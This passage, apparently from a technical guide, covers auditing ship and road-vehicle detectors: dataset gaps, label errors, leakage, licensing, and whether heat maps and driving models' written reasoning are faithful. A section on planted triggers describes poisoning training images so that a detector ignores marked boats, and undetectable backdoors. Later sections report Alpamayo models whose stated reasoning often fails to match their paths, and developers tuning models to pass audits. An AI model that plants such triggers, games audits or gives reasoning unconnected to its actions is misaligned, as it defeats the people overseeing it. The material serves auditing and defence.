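An operator can compare the training data's coverage with its own logs. If 30% of the encounters on a route happen after dark but only 3% of the training images were taken at night, the operator can spot the gap without seeing any images. It should also ask how many separate voyages the images came from, since 600 night images may all come from one night.

Suppliers of ship detectors have little public training data. *MULTIAQUA* (2025) reports that large maritime datasets are comparatively rare and mostly lack visually difficult scenes. *MariData* (2026) identifies dense fog and night as particular gaps. LaRS, one of the more varied datasets, covers lakes, rivers and seas. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) reports that it records 19 scene attributes. An auditor can use such attributes to count images by condition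 without opening them.

Many datasets also contain few small objects. Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *WUTDet*, counted the objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels in nine ship datasets, including their own. The public version of SeaShips, a widely used set of images from port cameras, has 15 such objects among 9,221, or 0.16%. The share is 0.46% in MVDD13 and 26% in WaterScenes.

A kayak would appear far smaller than that at the distance where an alarm is useful. If the mast camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes images 1,920 pixels wide, the image spans 2 × 600 × tan 30°, or about 693 metres, at a distance of 600 metres. That gives 2.8 pixels per metre, so a four-metre kayak seen from the side is 11 pixels long, and a paddler sitting a metre above the water is 3 pixels high. A detector trained on SeaShips alone would have had almost no training examples this small.

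The dataset that Liang and colleagues built has 100,576 images, and 35% of its ships are small, but all the video comes from the waters around Zhoushan in China, and every vessel has the same label, "ship". Of roughly 20,000 images reserved for validation and testing, 3,380 show fog but only 694 show rain and 578 show low light. The team also discarded frames that were badly blurred or had no ship in them. That makes sense for training, but a supplier that tested only on the remaining images would not know how often its detector raises an alarm over an empty sea, or how well it works with a smeared lens.

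### People whom driving datasets leave out

A bus company needs similar counts for pedestrians, but often nobody has made them. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, a review led by the European Commission's research centre, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) regard training data as the primary source of bias in perception, and note that large datasets usually lack the labels needed to look for it. Two common collections of pedestrian video, PIE and JAAD, have no labels for children, elderly people or wheelchair users, according to *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026). *PMMA* (2026) finds that widely used driving datasets do not distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without.

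For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), five annotators labelled more than 90,000 people in six driving datasets by attributes such as age and skin tone. About 1% were children, and fewer than 1% used a wheelchair or a device such as an electric scooter. Dark-skinned people made up 12% and 18% of the people in the two datasets recorded at least partly in the United States, and a smaller share in the others. In a shared sample, pairs of annotators agreed about age 95% of the time but about skin tone only 74%, so the counts by skin tone are less reliable.

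*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether eight research detectors perform worse for some groups, using 8,311 images from four sets of street scenes. The test included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. In the revised version of the study, the detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. All eight did significantly worse on children, although the sample had only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults.

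The first version of the study reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, by 7.5 percentage points. In the revision, which has the same numbers of labelled people, the average gap is 0.4 points and not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) still cites Li and colleagues for the original finding. It also cites another study that found better detection of light-skinned people, so the question is open. An operator should ask for skin-tone results for the detector it intends to buy.

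The gap for children is much better supported, but its cause is less clear. Children look smaller in the image, and detectors miss small objects more often. The danger to a child is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. If size is the problem, a sharper camera may help more than extra pictures of children. An operator can test this by comparing the miss rates for children and adults who appear equally tall in the image.

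Some gaps involve groups that nobody would think to list. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. The detectors were biased against people seen from the side, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road, and against people standing with their legs together. A coverage table divided by age, weather and light would not have shown either weakness.

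### Errors in the labels

Even the best-known driving datasets have many labelling errors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four standard datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. Experts then searched a sample of 500 or 600 images from each dataset for objects the original labellers had missed. They found that labels were missing for 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and 41.5% in KITTI, an older driving dataset.

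The KITTI figure of 22,710 missing boxes includes boxes in regions that the original team had deliberately marked as not worth labelling. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only clear cases at least 40 pixels high, the figure fell to 961, or 2.4% of the original number of labels. Badly placed boxes were then more common, at 5.5%. An operator should therefore agree with the supplier on the smallest object that needs a label before anyone counts errors, because a minimum height of 40 pixels would be useless for the kayak.

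Smaller checks of KITTI also found label errors. For *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), researchers corrected 97 images by hand, adding 430 boxes, adjusting 494 and removing 41. Almost all the added boxes were for cars, mostly distant or partly hidden ones. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate.

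Software can help find label errors. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) describes a method that uses a trained detector's loss on each object to flag suspicious labels for human review. But if the detector has learned to repeat a mistake, its loss will be low and the method will miss the mistake. The framework in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* missed up to 66% of the errors, and its evaluation showed that careless correction can add more errors than it removes. Software is therefore useful for cleaning a dataset, but an operator that wants to know the error rate needs people to check a random sample.

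### A label audit, and what it does to the 98%

Suppose the supplier of the small-craft detector lets the operator check 400 labels, chosen at random from the 5,000 in the test set. Two people who know the local boats draw their own boxes without seeing the supplier's labels, because Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators who were shown a proposed class tended to confirm it in some datasets. A third person settles any disagreement between the two.

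The auditors find that 12 of the 400 labels they checked are wrong, which gives an estimated error rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 5.2%. The supplier claims that the detector misses 2% of craft, so the labels may well be wrong more often than the detector is.

The effect on the claim depends on the kind of error. Suppose each wrong label marks a patch of foam while the real boat is elsewhere in the image. If the detector also marked the foam and failed to detect the boat, the supplier counted a miss as a success. In the worst case, this happened with every wrong label and the true detection rate is 98 − 3 = 95%, or 92.8% at the upper end of the interval. If the detector found the real boats and the supplier counted them as misses, the true rate could be as high as 100%. After the audit, the operator therefore knows only that the true rate is between about 93% and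 100%. To narrow that range, the auditors should recheck all 100 recorded misses, which is quick, and a larger sample of the successes.

The errors may also be concentrated in one part of the data. One in ten of the supplier's labels came from the night, so the sample would contain about 40 night labels. If all 12 errors were among them, 30% of the night labels would be wrong, and the 80% detection rate at night could really be anywhere from 50% to 100%. An operator that sails at night should draw a separate sample of 400 night labels.

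Checking existing labels cannot reveal boats that nobody labelled, so auditors have to search a sample of whole images. Suppose 11% of the craft have no label, as with the objects in Cityscapes. If the detector finds 98% of the labelled craft but only half of the unlabelled ones, because they are small and far away, its true detection rate is 0.89 × 98% + 0.11 × 50%, or about 93%. If the auditors can't make out a distant kayak either, they need a craft whose position they know from tracking.

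### Test images that resemble training images

The supplier should record which images it kept together when it divided the data. Splitting by voyage or drive is much safer than splitting by image. Liang and colleagues took a frame from their videos every one to five seconds, removed very similar ones and divided the rest into three sets, 80:10:10. They describe balancing the sets by object size and type of scene, but do not mention keeping voyages apart. A ship at 10 knots moves only 26 metres in five seconds, so a distant vessel looks much the same from one frame to the next.

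An engineer can search for such leakage with software that reduces each image to a short fingerprint, so that similar images get similar fingerprints. The engineer compares every test image with every training image and inspects the closest pairs. The supplier can hand over the fingerprints without the images, which may ease its worries about secrecy. Pictures of open sea look alike even when they come from different years, so the engineer also needs the date, time and camera of each image.

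Leakage can make the miss rate look much lower than it is on unfamiliar images. Suppose the supplier reports that the detector finds 98% of the craft in the test set. If 40% of the craft appear in near-duplicates of training images, and the detector finds 99.8% of those, then it finds only 96.8% of the others, because 0.4 × 99.8 + 0.6 × 96.8 = 98. It therefore misses 3.2% of craft in unfamiliar images, which is 60% more than the 2% it misses overall.

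An operator that has only the model can ensure that its test images were not in the training set by recording them after the supplier has finished training. But if the supplier later receives those images to improve the product, the operator has to record another set for the next test.

### Licences and privacy

An operator can start checking whether the data was used lawfully by looking at the licence for each source. The KITTI dataset, for example, is free to download, but its licence excludes commercial use. The operator should ask for a list of sources with the licence for each and the date the supplier obtained it. The supplier can also compare its images' fingerprints with those of images in well-known public datasets to find copies whose source is missing from the list.

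The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to video of streets and harbours when someone in the footage is identifiable, for example by their face or number plate. A yacht's registration number may also identify its owner. A company needs a legal basis for using such footage. It cannot realistically get consent from everyone on a quay, so it will usually rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the privacy of the people filmed. Large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place also requires a data protection impact assessment. Bureau Veritas includes these assessments among its confidentiality measures, and wants people to be able to see, correct and request deletion of their data.

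Deleting a picture does not undo its effect on a network already trained on it. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a company using a model developed by someone else should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer unlawfully processed any personal data the model still contains. A shipping company that uses such a model could therefore have to answer questions about training images it has never seen.

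China's rules on vehicle data, in force since October 2021, are more specific. They class video from outside the car that contains faces or number plates as "important data", which companies must store in China and may send abroad only after a security assessment. A company that sends such footage out of the car without the consent of the people filmed must anonymize it, for instance by blurring faces. A bus company that buys a system trained on Chinese streets should ask where the supplier stored and processed the video. The rules apply to cars, so harbour video in China falls under the general laws on personal information and data security.

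An operator can run face and number-plate readers on a random sample of the images. If the readers find nothing in 1,000 images, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the full set contain anything those readers can recognize, which could still be up to 150 images in a set of 50,000. The International Transport Forum recommends that public authorities or vetted third parties be able to verify how companies acquired and processed their data, which would spare each operator from repeating the work.

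### Planted triggers

A person with access to the training data can plant a weakness that ordinary tests will not reveal. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a classifier of US traffic signs that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when a particular sticker was on them. An attacker could make the small-craft detector overlook certain boats by adding an orange square to the hulls in a few hundred training images and deleting the boxes around those boats. The network would learn that a hull with an orange square is not a boat. The held-out images contain no orange squares, so the detection rate would remain 98%.

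A label audit may miss the attack. If someone altered 250 of 50,000 images, a random sample of 400 has a 13% chance of containing none of them, and if they altered only 50, the chance is 67%. An auditor who finds one might mistake the missing box for a careless error, so it helps to compare all the faulty images and look for a mark they share.

A tester who has the model's parameters can search for a patch that makes the detector miss boats in many different images. Research on adversarial patterns has shown that such a patch exists for most networks. A planted trigger is more likely if the patch is unusually small and works in almost every image. The tester can judge what is unusual by repeating the search on a network trained on data from another source. Without the parameters, the tester can only try marks that seem likely to be triggers.

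Finding no trigger is weak evidence that none was planted. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if standard digital signatures are secure, a dishonest trainer can plant a trigger that nobody could feasibly find just by running the model. Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that security audits of vehicle AI lack realistic models of what attackers would do, that there are no real incidents to learn from, and that developers may tune models to pass the audit.

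Preventing tampering is more dependable than detecting it. The supplier should log who can change images and labels. It should also record a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, for each version of the dataset. A matching hash shows that the data has not changed since the supplier recorded the hash, but not that the data was clean then. NI692 calls for access controls, but a separate set of rules covers cybersecurity, so an operator should ask for evidence on both. For a coastal cargo ship, a careless labelling contractor is probably a greater risk than a saboteur.

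### Synthetic images and pretrained models

Suppliers use synthetic images to fill gaps in camera footage. *SimuShips* (2022) presents simulated scenes in clear, cloudy and foggy weather, from afternoon to night. The labels are exact because the software places each ship. The vessels range from motorboats to cargo ships but include no kayaks. *MariData* instead translates real images from one condition to another. It uses synthetic data partly because waves and floating objects keep moving, so no one can photograph exactly the same scene by day and by night.

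The International Transport Forum warns that synthetic data can introduce new biases. A program that adds fog might blur large ships realistically but erase a kayak and leave its label in place, which would teach the detector to report boats in empty fog. Altering photographs also adds no new boats, so ten thousand night scenes made from 200 photographs show only the boats in those 200. The supplier should state what share of each set is synthetic and keep synthetic images out of the main test. It can also train the detector with and without them and compare the two versions on real images.

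Many suppliers save time and data by adapting a network that someone else has trained on general photographs. In NI692's example, the "model origin" entry lists a pretrained ResNet50, a common network design, but not who trained it or on which images. Copies of ResNet50 are often pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs whose terms of access restrict it to non-commercial research. It is unsettled whether that restriction extends to a product built on such a network.

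Faults in a base model can also carry over to the model built from it. When Gu and colleagues retrained their traffic-sign network for another task, the trigger they had planted still worked, lowering accuracy by 25% on average when it was present. The base model may also have learned from public images that the supplier later used as a test set. The operator should ask for the base model's publisher, version, licence and training data, and for proof that the file's hash matches the publisher's. If the origin is unknown, the safest course is for the supplier to retrain from a base model with a documented history and compare the results.

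### What a model can reveal about its training data

When the supplier withholds the data, an operator may try to use the model to infer what it contained. A membership test checks whether a particular image was in the training set. The tester runs the model on that image and on similar images that were certainly not in the set. A much lower loss on that image than on the others suggests that the model was trained on it.

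The test's false alarm rate is hard to measure. Suppose an operator suspects that a supplier trained on 1,000 of its harbour images without permission, and the test flags 50 of them. If the test wrongly flags 5% of unseen images, it would flag about 50 even if the supplier had used none of them. To measure that 5%, the operator needs unseen images from the same harbour, cameras and season, and even small differences between these and the suspect images can distort the result. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that for this reason such tests generally cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data.

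An operator that shares its own video can prepare to check whether a later model was trained on it. Before sharing the video, the operator creates 100 faint random patterns, picks one at random, adds it to some of the frames and keeps the other 99 secret. Because the choice was random, a model that was not trained on the video has a 1 in 100 chance of having a lower loss on the chosen pattern than on any of the others.

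Membership tests also work only for images that the tester already has. They cannot list the supplier's sources or count the night scenes in the training data. Poor detection at night might come from too few night images, wrong labels or a weak camera, and the operator would need the data to tell which.

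## Do explanations of a model's output count as evidence?

An operator that cannot see the training data can still study how the detector reacts to an image. If the detector misses kayaks at night, an explanation might show whether it relies on the hull, the paddler or the wake, which would suggest what to test next. An explanation is useful evidence only if it describes what the network computed, but researchers have found that some popular explanations barely depend on the network.

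### Four kinds of explanation

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected an output. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the score for "boat" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a common method, works with larger regions. It uses a late layer of the network, where each unit responds to some pattern. It weights the units by how strongly they raise the score, then adds up their responses at each place in the image. If the colour falls on a kayak's wake and not on its hull, the operator has good reason to test the model on a stationary kayak, which leaves no wake.

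Feature contributions assign each input a numerical share of the output. They suit components whose inputs are already separate quantities, such as the temperatures and pressures in an engine.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the alarm would have sounded if the kayak had been 50 metres closer. A contrastive explanation compares the output with a particular alternative, such as why a planner turned to starboard instead of slowing down. McDermid and colleagues note from research in the social sciences that people tend to prefer contrastive explanations. The advantage of a counterfactual is that an operator can check it by making the change and running the system again. The change also has to mean something to a person. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid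 and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples, which often change the input in ways nobody can see.

Some models, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few measurements, are readable and need no separate explanation. Jia and colleagues caution that even these become hard to follow when they have more inputs than a person can keep in mind. A readable planner may also get its inputs from an opaque detector. A rule to slow down when a craft is within 600 metres is easy to understand, but it does nothing if the detector misses the craft.

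### Dividing the credit between a camera and a radar

Many tools that calculate feature contributions use Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. These tools treat the inputs as players and the model's output as the winnings, then work out each player's fair share.

Suppose a detector combines a camera with a radar. Its confidence that a boat is ahead is 0.1 with neither sensor, 0.5 with the camera alone, 0.3 with the radar alone and 0.9 with both. How much each sensor adds depends on which one joins first, so the method averages over the possible orders:

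| Order | Camera adds | Radar adds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera first | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Radar first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The camera contributes 0.5 and the radar 0.3. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the output when the model has only that group. With twenty inputs, each share involves more than half a million such groups, so practical tools usually estimate the shares.

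If the camera failed, the detector's confidence would fall by 0.6, not by the camera's 0.5 share, because the radar alone gives 0.3. If the alarm sounds above 0.4, the camera could trigger it alone but the radar could not, which matters more to a ship's officer than either share.

The shares also depend on which image represents "no camera". The network still needs an input, so the engineer has to choose a substitute, such as a grey image or a picture of empty sea. A picture of empty sea is evidence that no boat is present. If it lowered the confidence to 0.05 without radar and to 0.1 with radar, the camera's share would rise to 0.625 and the radar's would fall to 0.225, although the detector and its output of 0.9 had not changed. A supplier that reports contributions should state which substitute it used.

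### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it identifies the factors that actually produced the output. In the earlier example of a system that took snow as evidence of a bear, a faithful heat map would colour the snow and look wrong, while an unfaithful one might colour the bear and look right. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) describes both possibilities and therefore measures a map's placement separately from its faithfulness. An operator that judged maps by whether the colour fell on the boat would sometimes choose a misleading one.

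The best-known tests of faithfulness come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the heat maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when that learning is erased. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

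Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which produces crisp and attractive outlines, failed, and its maps barely changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. For some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized many layers, although the numbers behind the map had changed. People looking at such maps could easily have thought the network still recognized the bird.

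*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the task and the images. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing a test is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but not enough to reject it. Passing shows that a map depends on the network, but not that it depends on it in the right way.

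*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the randomization tests to detectors like those on ships and cars. An operator can ask its supplier to run these tests, since the supplier has the model's parameters. The tests are easy, so a supplier that offers heat maps as evidence should already have run them.

### Newer tests give different rankings

Researchers now often measure faithfulness by deletion. They cover the parts of an image that the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, the confidence should fall much faster than when they cover parts at random.

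The result depends heavily on what covers the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared heat-map methods on a network that classifies breast scans. The table gives the network's average confidence during the deletion, so a lower number indicates a more faithful map.

| Order of deletion | Black patches | Patches removed from the calculation |
|---|---|---|
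| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method did much better than chance. The researchers think the patches disturbed the network wherever they fell because they were darker than anything in a real scan. When they removed patches from the network's calculation instead, the differences between methods became clear. Most of the methods that explain a particular diagnosis had coloured the tumour in malignant cases, yet their scores differed substantially.

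The network was right only 57% of the time, and breast scans look very different from images of a harbour, so the ranking may not hold for a boat detector. The finding that the type of patch matters is more useful. An operator could run a similar test by copying water from elsewhere in the image over the area that the map marks most strongly, then comparing the fall in confidence with the fall after covering a random area of the same size. If the map marks a kayak's wake, for example, the operator would cover the wake and leave the kayak visible.

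Heat maps can also answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "why a husky?" from "why a husky and not a Shih Tzu?" and finds that existing measures mostly test answers to the first, simpler question. An operator investigating a missed kayak may need to ask the second kind, such as why the network reported driftwood and not a boat.

### Cars that state their reasons

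Some driving models now produce explanations in words. Nvidia's Alpamayo family consists of vision-language-action models, which take camera images and the car's recent movement and generate a sentence about what to do and why, along with a path for the next few seconds. A typical sentence is an instruction to move slightly left because a stopped truck blocks the right side. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia argues that such sentences make decisions easier to interpret and could allow safety checks while the car is driving.

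These are commercial products as well as research models. According to TMTPost's Chinese-language report *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型*, Nvidia opened Alpamayo 2 Super to commercial use in August 2026, and the model's reasoning output helps developers verify driving decisions. A robotaxi firm could therefore build its service on such a model and offer the model's written reasoning to an assessor.

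Nvidia's training method gives some reason for doubt. The model learned to imitate explanations that people and software wrote for recorded drives. Those explanations are observers' accounts of how someone else drove, and nothing in this step trains the model to report its own calculation. Nvidia then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve the explanations and make them agree with the path. It reports that this raised the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another AI model, by 45%, and the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%.

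The path a driving model plans does not have to depend on the explanation it writes. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of Alpamayo that draws the path has access to everything the language part has stored, including its processed images and motion history. It could therefore draw a sensible path from the images without using the explanation.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. Under its definition of strict faithfulness, changing the model's stated reasoning should change its action to match. For example, if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car's path should turn right. Strict faithfulness requires the words and path to agree, but agreement does not prove it, because a model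 can work out the path separately and still produce a sentence that fits.

Foutter and colleagues examined whether better driving went with better explanations. An annotator compared the outputs of two Alpamayo versions, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without, on 200 driving samples. The version with reinforcement learning often produced more accurate paths even when its explanation was no better or did not fit the scene. The researchers call the link inconclusive, and one annotator's judgments of 200 samples are not enough to settle the question.

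### Do the stated reasons produce the manoeuvre?

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) describes a more direct test. They changed the meaning of a sentence that a model had generated, fed it back and measured how far the path moved. Any change in wording can disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a rephrasing that kept the meaning. They also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

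Rewriting the decision in the sentence, for example from left to right, moved the path of Alpamayo-1.5 by an average of 0.64 metres more than rephrasing did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so the sentence had only about a fifth as much effect as the cameras. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless symbols affected the path far more than changing its meaning. These models seemed to depend on having some text in that position, but its content mattered little.

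It may be good for safety if changing the text has only a small effect on the driving. If someone inserts a false statement that a crossing is clear while a pedestrian is on it, a car that relies on its cameras is safer than one that relies on the text. But the more a model can correct for a wrong sentence, the less the sentence explains its driving.

Manalu and colleagues also left the sentences alone and checked whether the path ended on the side that the sentence had stated.

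| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 scenes | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The two Alpamayo models' explanations predicted the side about as well as a coin toss would have. This may make the models look worse than they are, because they often describe a slight move around an obstacle. A car that moves right to pass a truck may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path, or the road may bend left. A fairer test would measure the car's position in its lane as it passed the truck. The version of Alpamayo-R1 tested was not trained with reinforcement learning, so its result does not contradict Nvidia's 37% improvement. But Alpamayo-1.5 had that training and did no better.

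The text AutoVLA produced usually agreed with the path it planned, but changing the text's meaning hardly changed the path. One likely reason is that AutoVLA receives a route instruction such as "turn left", which could produce both the sentence and the turn. An assessor who only checked whether the text and path agreed would have concluded that the text explained the path.

The sentences did respond to the scene. When the researchers erased an object that a sentence had named, such as a parked truck, the new sentence no longer mentioned it. But the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre described in the new sentence. An operator can run the same test on its own footage if it can run the model on edited video.

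Training may make explanations more faithful. Foutter and colleagues built a critic, a second model that scores whether each step of the reasoning fits the scene, the previous step and the action, and used its scores as a reward. Their measure of faithfulness rose by 4% compared with the best existing training for consistency, and the model responded 1.6 times as strongly to unusual changes in a scene. However, the critic measures only agreement, so a high score cannot rule out that something other than the stated reasoning produced the path.

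Newer models may not leave a complete record of their reasoning. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller version for use inside the car. To save computing time, it generates reasoning only when needed, so if it treats the seconds before a crash as routine driving, there may be no reasoning to read afterwards. NVIDIA also trains it with AlpaJudge, a model that scores reasoning in line with human ratings. This training should make the reasoning more convincing, but a separate test is needed to show whether it also makes the reasoning more faithful. The counterfactual results above are for earlier Alpamayo models, so an operator that buys a newer one should ask for the same tests on that version.

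### How four deck officers used explanations

A supervisor needs enough information to decide whether to accept a manoeuvre or take over, but not a complete account of the software. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive explanations as support for this decision with four experienced mariners, who all held or had held management-level deck officer certificates.

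The collision-avoidance planner in the study gives each possible manoeuvre seven costs, such as collision risk, breaches of the collision rules and departures from the planned course, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The planner is not a machine-learning model. To explain why it chose one manoeuvre over another, the software finds the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre has the largest advantage and states it in a short sentence.

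Suppose a turn to starboard has a collision cost of 2 and a course cost of 5, while staying on course has a collision cost of 12 and a course cost of 0. The planner chooses the turn because its total cost is 7 rather than 12, and the explanation is that the turn passes farther from the other ship. This explanation is faithful but incomplete. It is based on the costs that decided the choice, but the method selects only points in favour of the proposal. The officer therefore isn't told that staying on course was better by 5 on course cost, which a supervisor deciding whether to object would also want to know.

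Each officer watched four videos of simulated encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. All four officers accepted it in both encounters with one other vessel. Three declined it in one of the encounters with several vessels, and one declined it in the other. The three wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a different manoeuvre, even one that departed from the collision rules. An explanation drawn from the planner's costs could not have addressed the three officers' concern, because none of the seven costs covers an agreement by radio.

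The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was enough for their decision, and their answers suggested a higher workload. One paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

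That opinion remains untested. The officers could pause and rewind the videos, nobody timed them, and there was no comparison group without explanations. Jose and colleagues also warn that people may rate a new tool highly because it is new. The study offers good design ideas, such as showing explanations only on request and letting officers pick the alternative, but it is not evidence that the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

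### Workload, over-trust and time to take over

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* examined 100 studies of autonomous ships published between 2015 and March 2025. It found that unsafe human actions cluster around handovers and emergencies, when a supervisor has the least time to read. It proposes a display that estimates the supervisor's state and adjusts the content and timing of its explanations to match. The display is meant to reduce workload and speed up takeovers, but an operator should not treat these aims as results.

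In a driving simulator, Jeamin Koo and colleagues found in 2015 that drivers performed best when an automatic braking system told them both what it was doing and why, but hearing both also made them feel worse. Drivers who were told only what the car was doing drove poorly.

There is more worrying evidence that explanations can lead people to trust a model too much. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people answering questions more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. In experiments published the same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Neither study tested ship's officers, whose training may make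 them harder to persuade. McDermid and colleagues also warn that explanations presented as more rigorous and complete than they are lead to unjustified trust.

The time an explanation takes is easier to estimate. In the register for the small-craft detector, an officer had as little as 20 seconds to respond to an approaching kayak. At four words a second, a 20-word explanation would take five seconds. It would have to save at least that much time elsewhere, for instance by directing the officer's eyes to the right place, which a box on the display may do faster.

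An explanation that appears only with an alarm cannot help officers notice a kayak that the detector missed. They may even keep a poorer lookout if good explanations make them trust the detector more. An operator should therefore measure how often officers spot craft that the detector misses, with and without the explanations.

Under the MASS Code, supervisors are expected to understand outputs and intervene (8.7.1). An operator can use a simulator to test whether explanations help them do this. The operator would show officers the same encounters with and without explanations, include some bad proposals, and record how many of those the officers accept and how long they take to act. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% in the share of bad proposals accepted, the operator would need about 60 bad proposals with explanations and about 60 without, whereas Jose and colleagues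 had 16 decisions in total.

### Does safety require an explanation?

One argument for counting explanations as evidence is that testers check only what they think of checking. Nobody can write a complete requirement for recognizing a boat, so an expert has to judge whether the model relies on sensible features. Jia and colleagues discuss a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. They argue that where requirements are not explicit, explanations let clinicians check directly that predictions rest on valid clinical factors. A heat map could likewise have shown that the bear detector relied on snow before anyone thought of testing it on a photograph of a bear on grass. Another argument is that people hurt by a decision can reasonably expect someone to explain it. But Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are "not sufficient in themselves" to assure safety. McDermid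 and colleagues add that such explanations describe how a model reached its output but do not justify it. Justifying the output still requires people to answer for the data and the design.

The opposing view is that thorough testing is enough. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments, such as aspirin, that doctors could show to be effective decades before anyone understood how they worked. Waymo's record of fewer injury crashes is persuasive for the same reason, since crashes can be counted without interpreting a network. *The Machine Learning Validation Challenge*, an article from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, answers the complaint about black boxes largely with data reviews, separate test data, attempts to break the algorithm and independent review.

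Even so, RSSB wants both prediction and explanation. It gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from internet searches. The system matched the data very closely in 2009 but failed a few years later when people's searches changed. A model can perform well for reasons that stop holding, and its past results won't show that this is about to happen. The case for relying on test results alone is also much stronger for a fleet with hundreds of millions of miles than for an operator with ten buses.

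In 2019, Cynthia Rudin proposed a third course, which is to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argued that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also argued that readable models are not generally less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities. The earlier example of predicting on which side ships would pass supports this, since the weighted sum came within half a percentage point of the neural network. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple linear methods remain a foundation of engine failure forecasting, although they often struggle with complicated behaviour.

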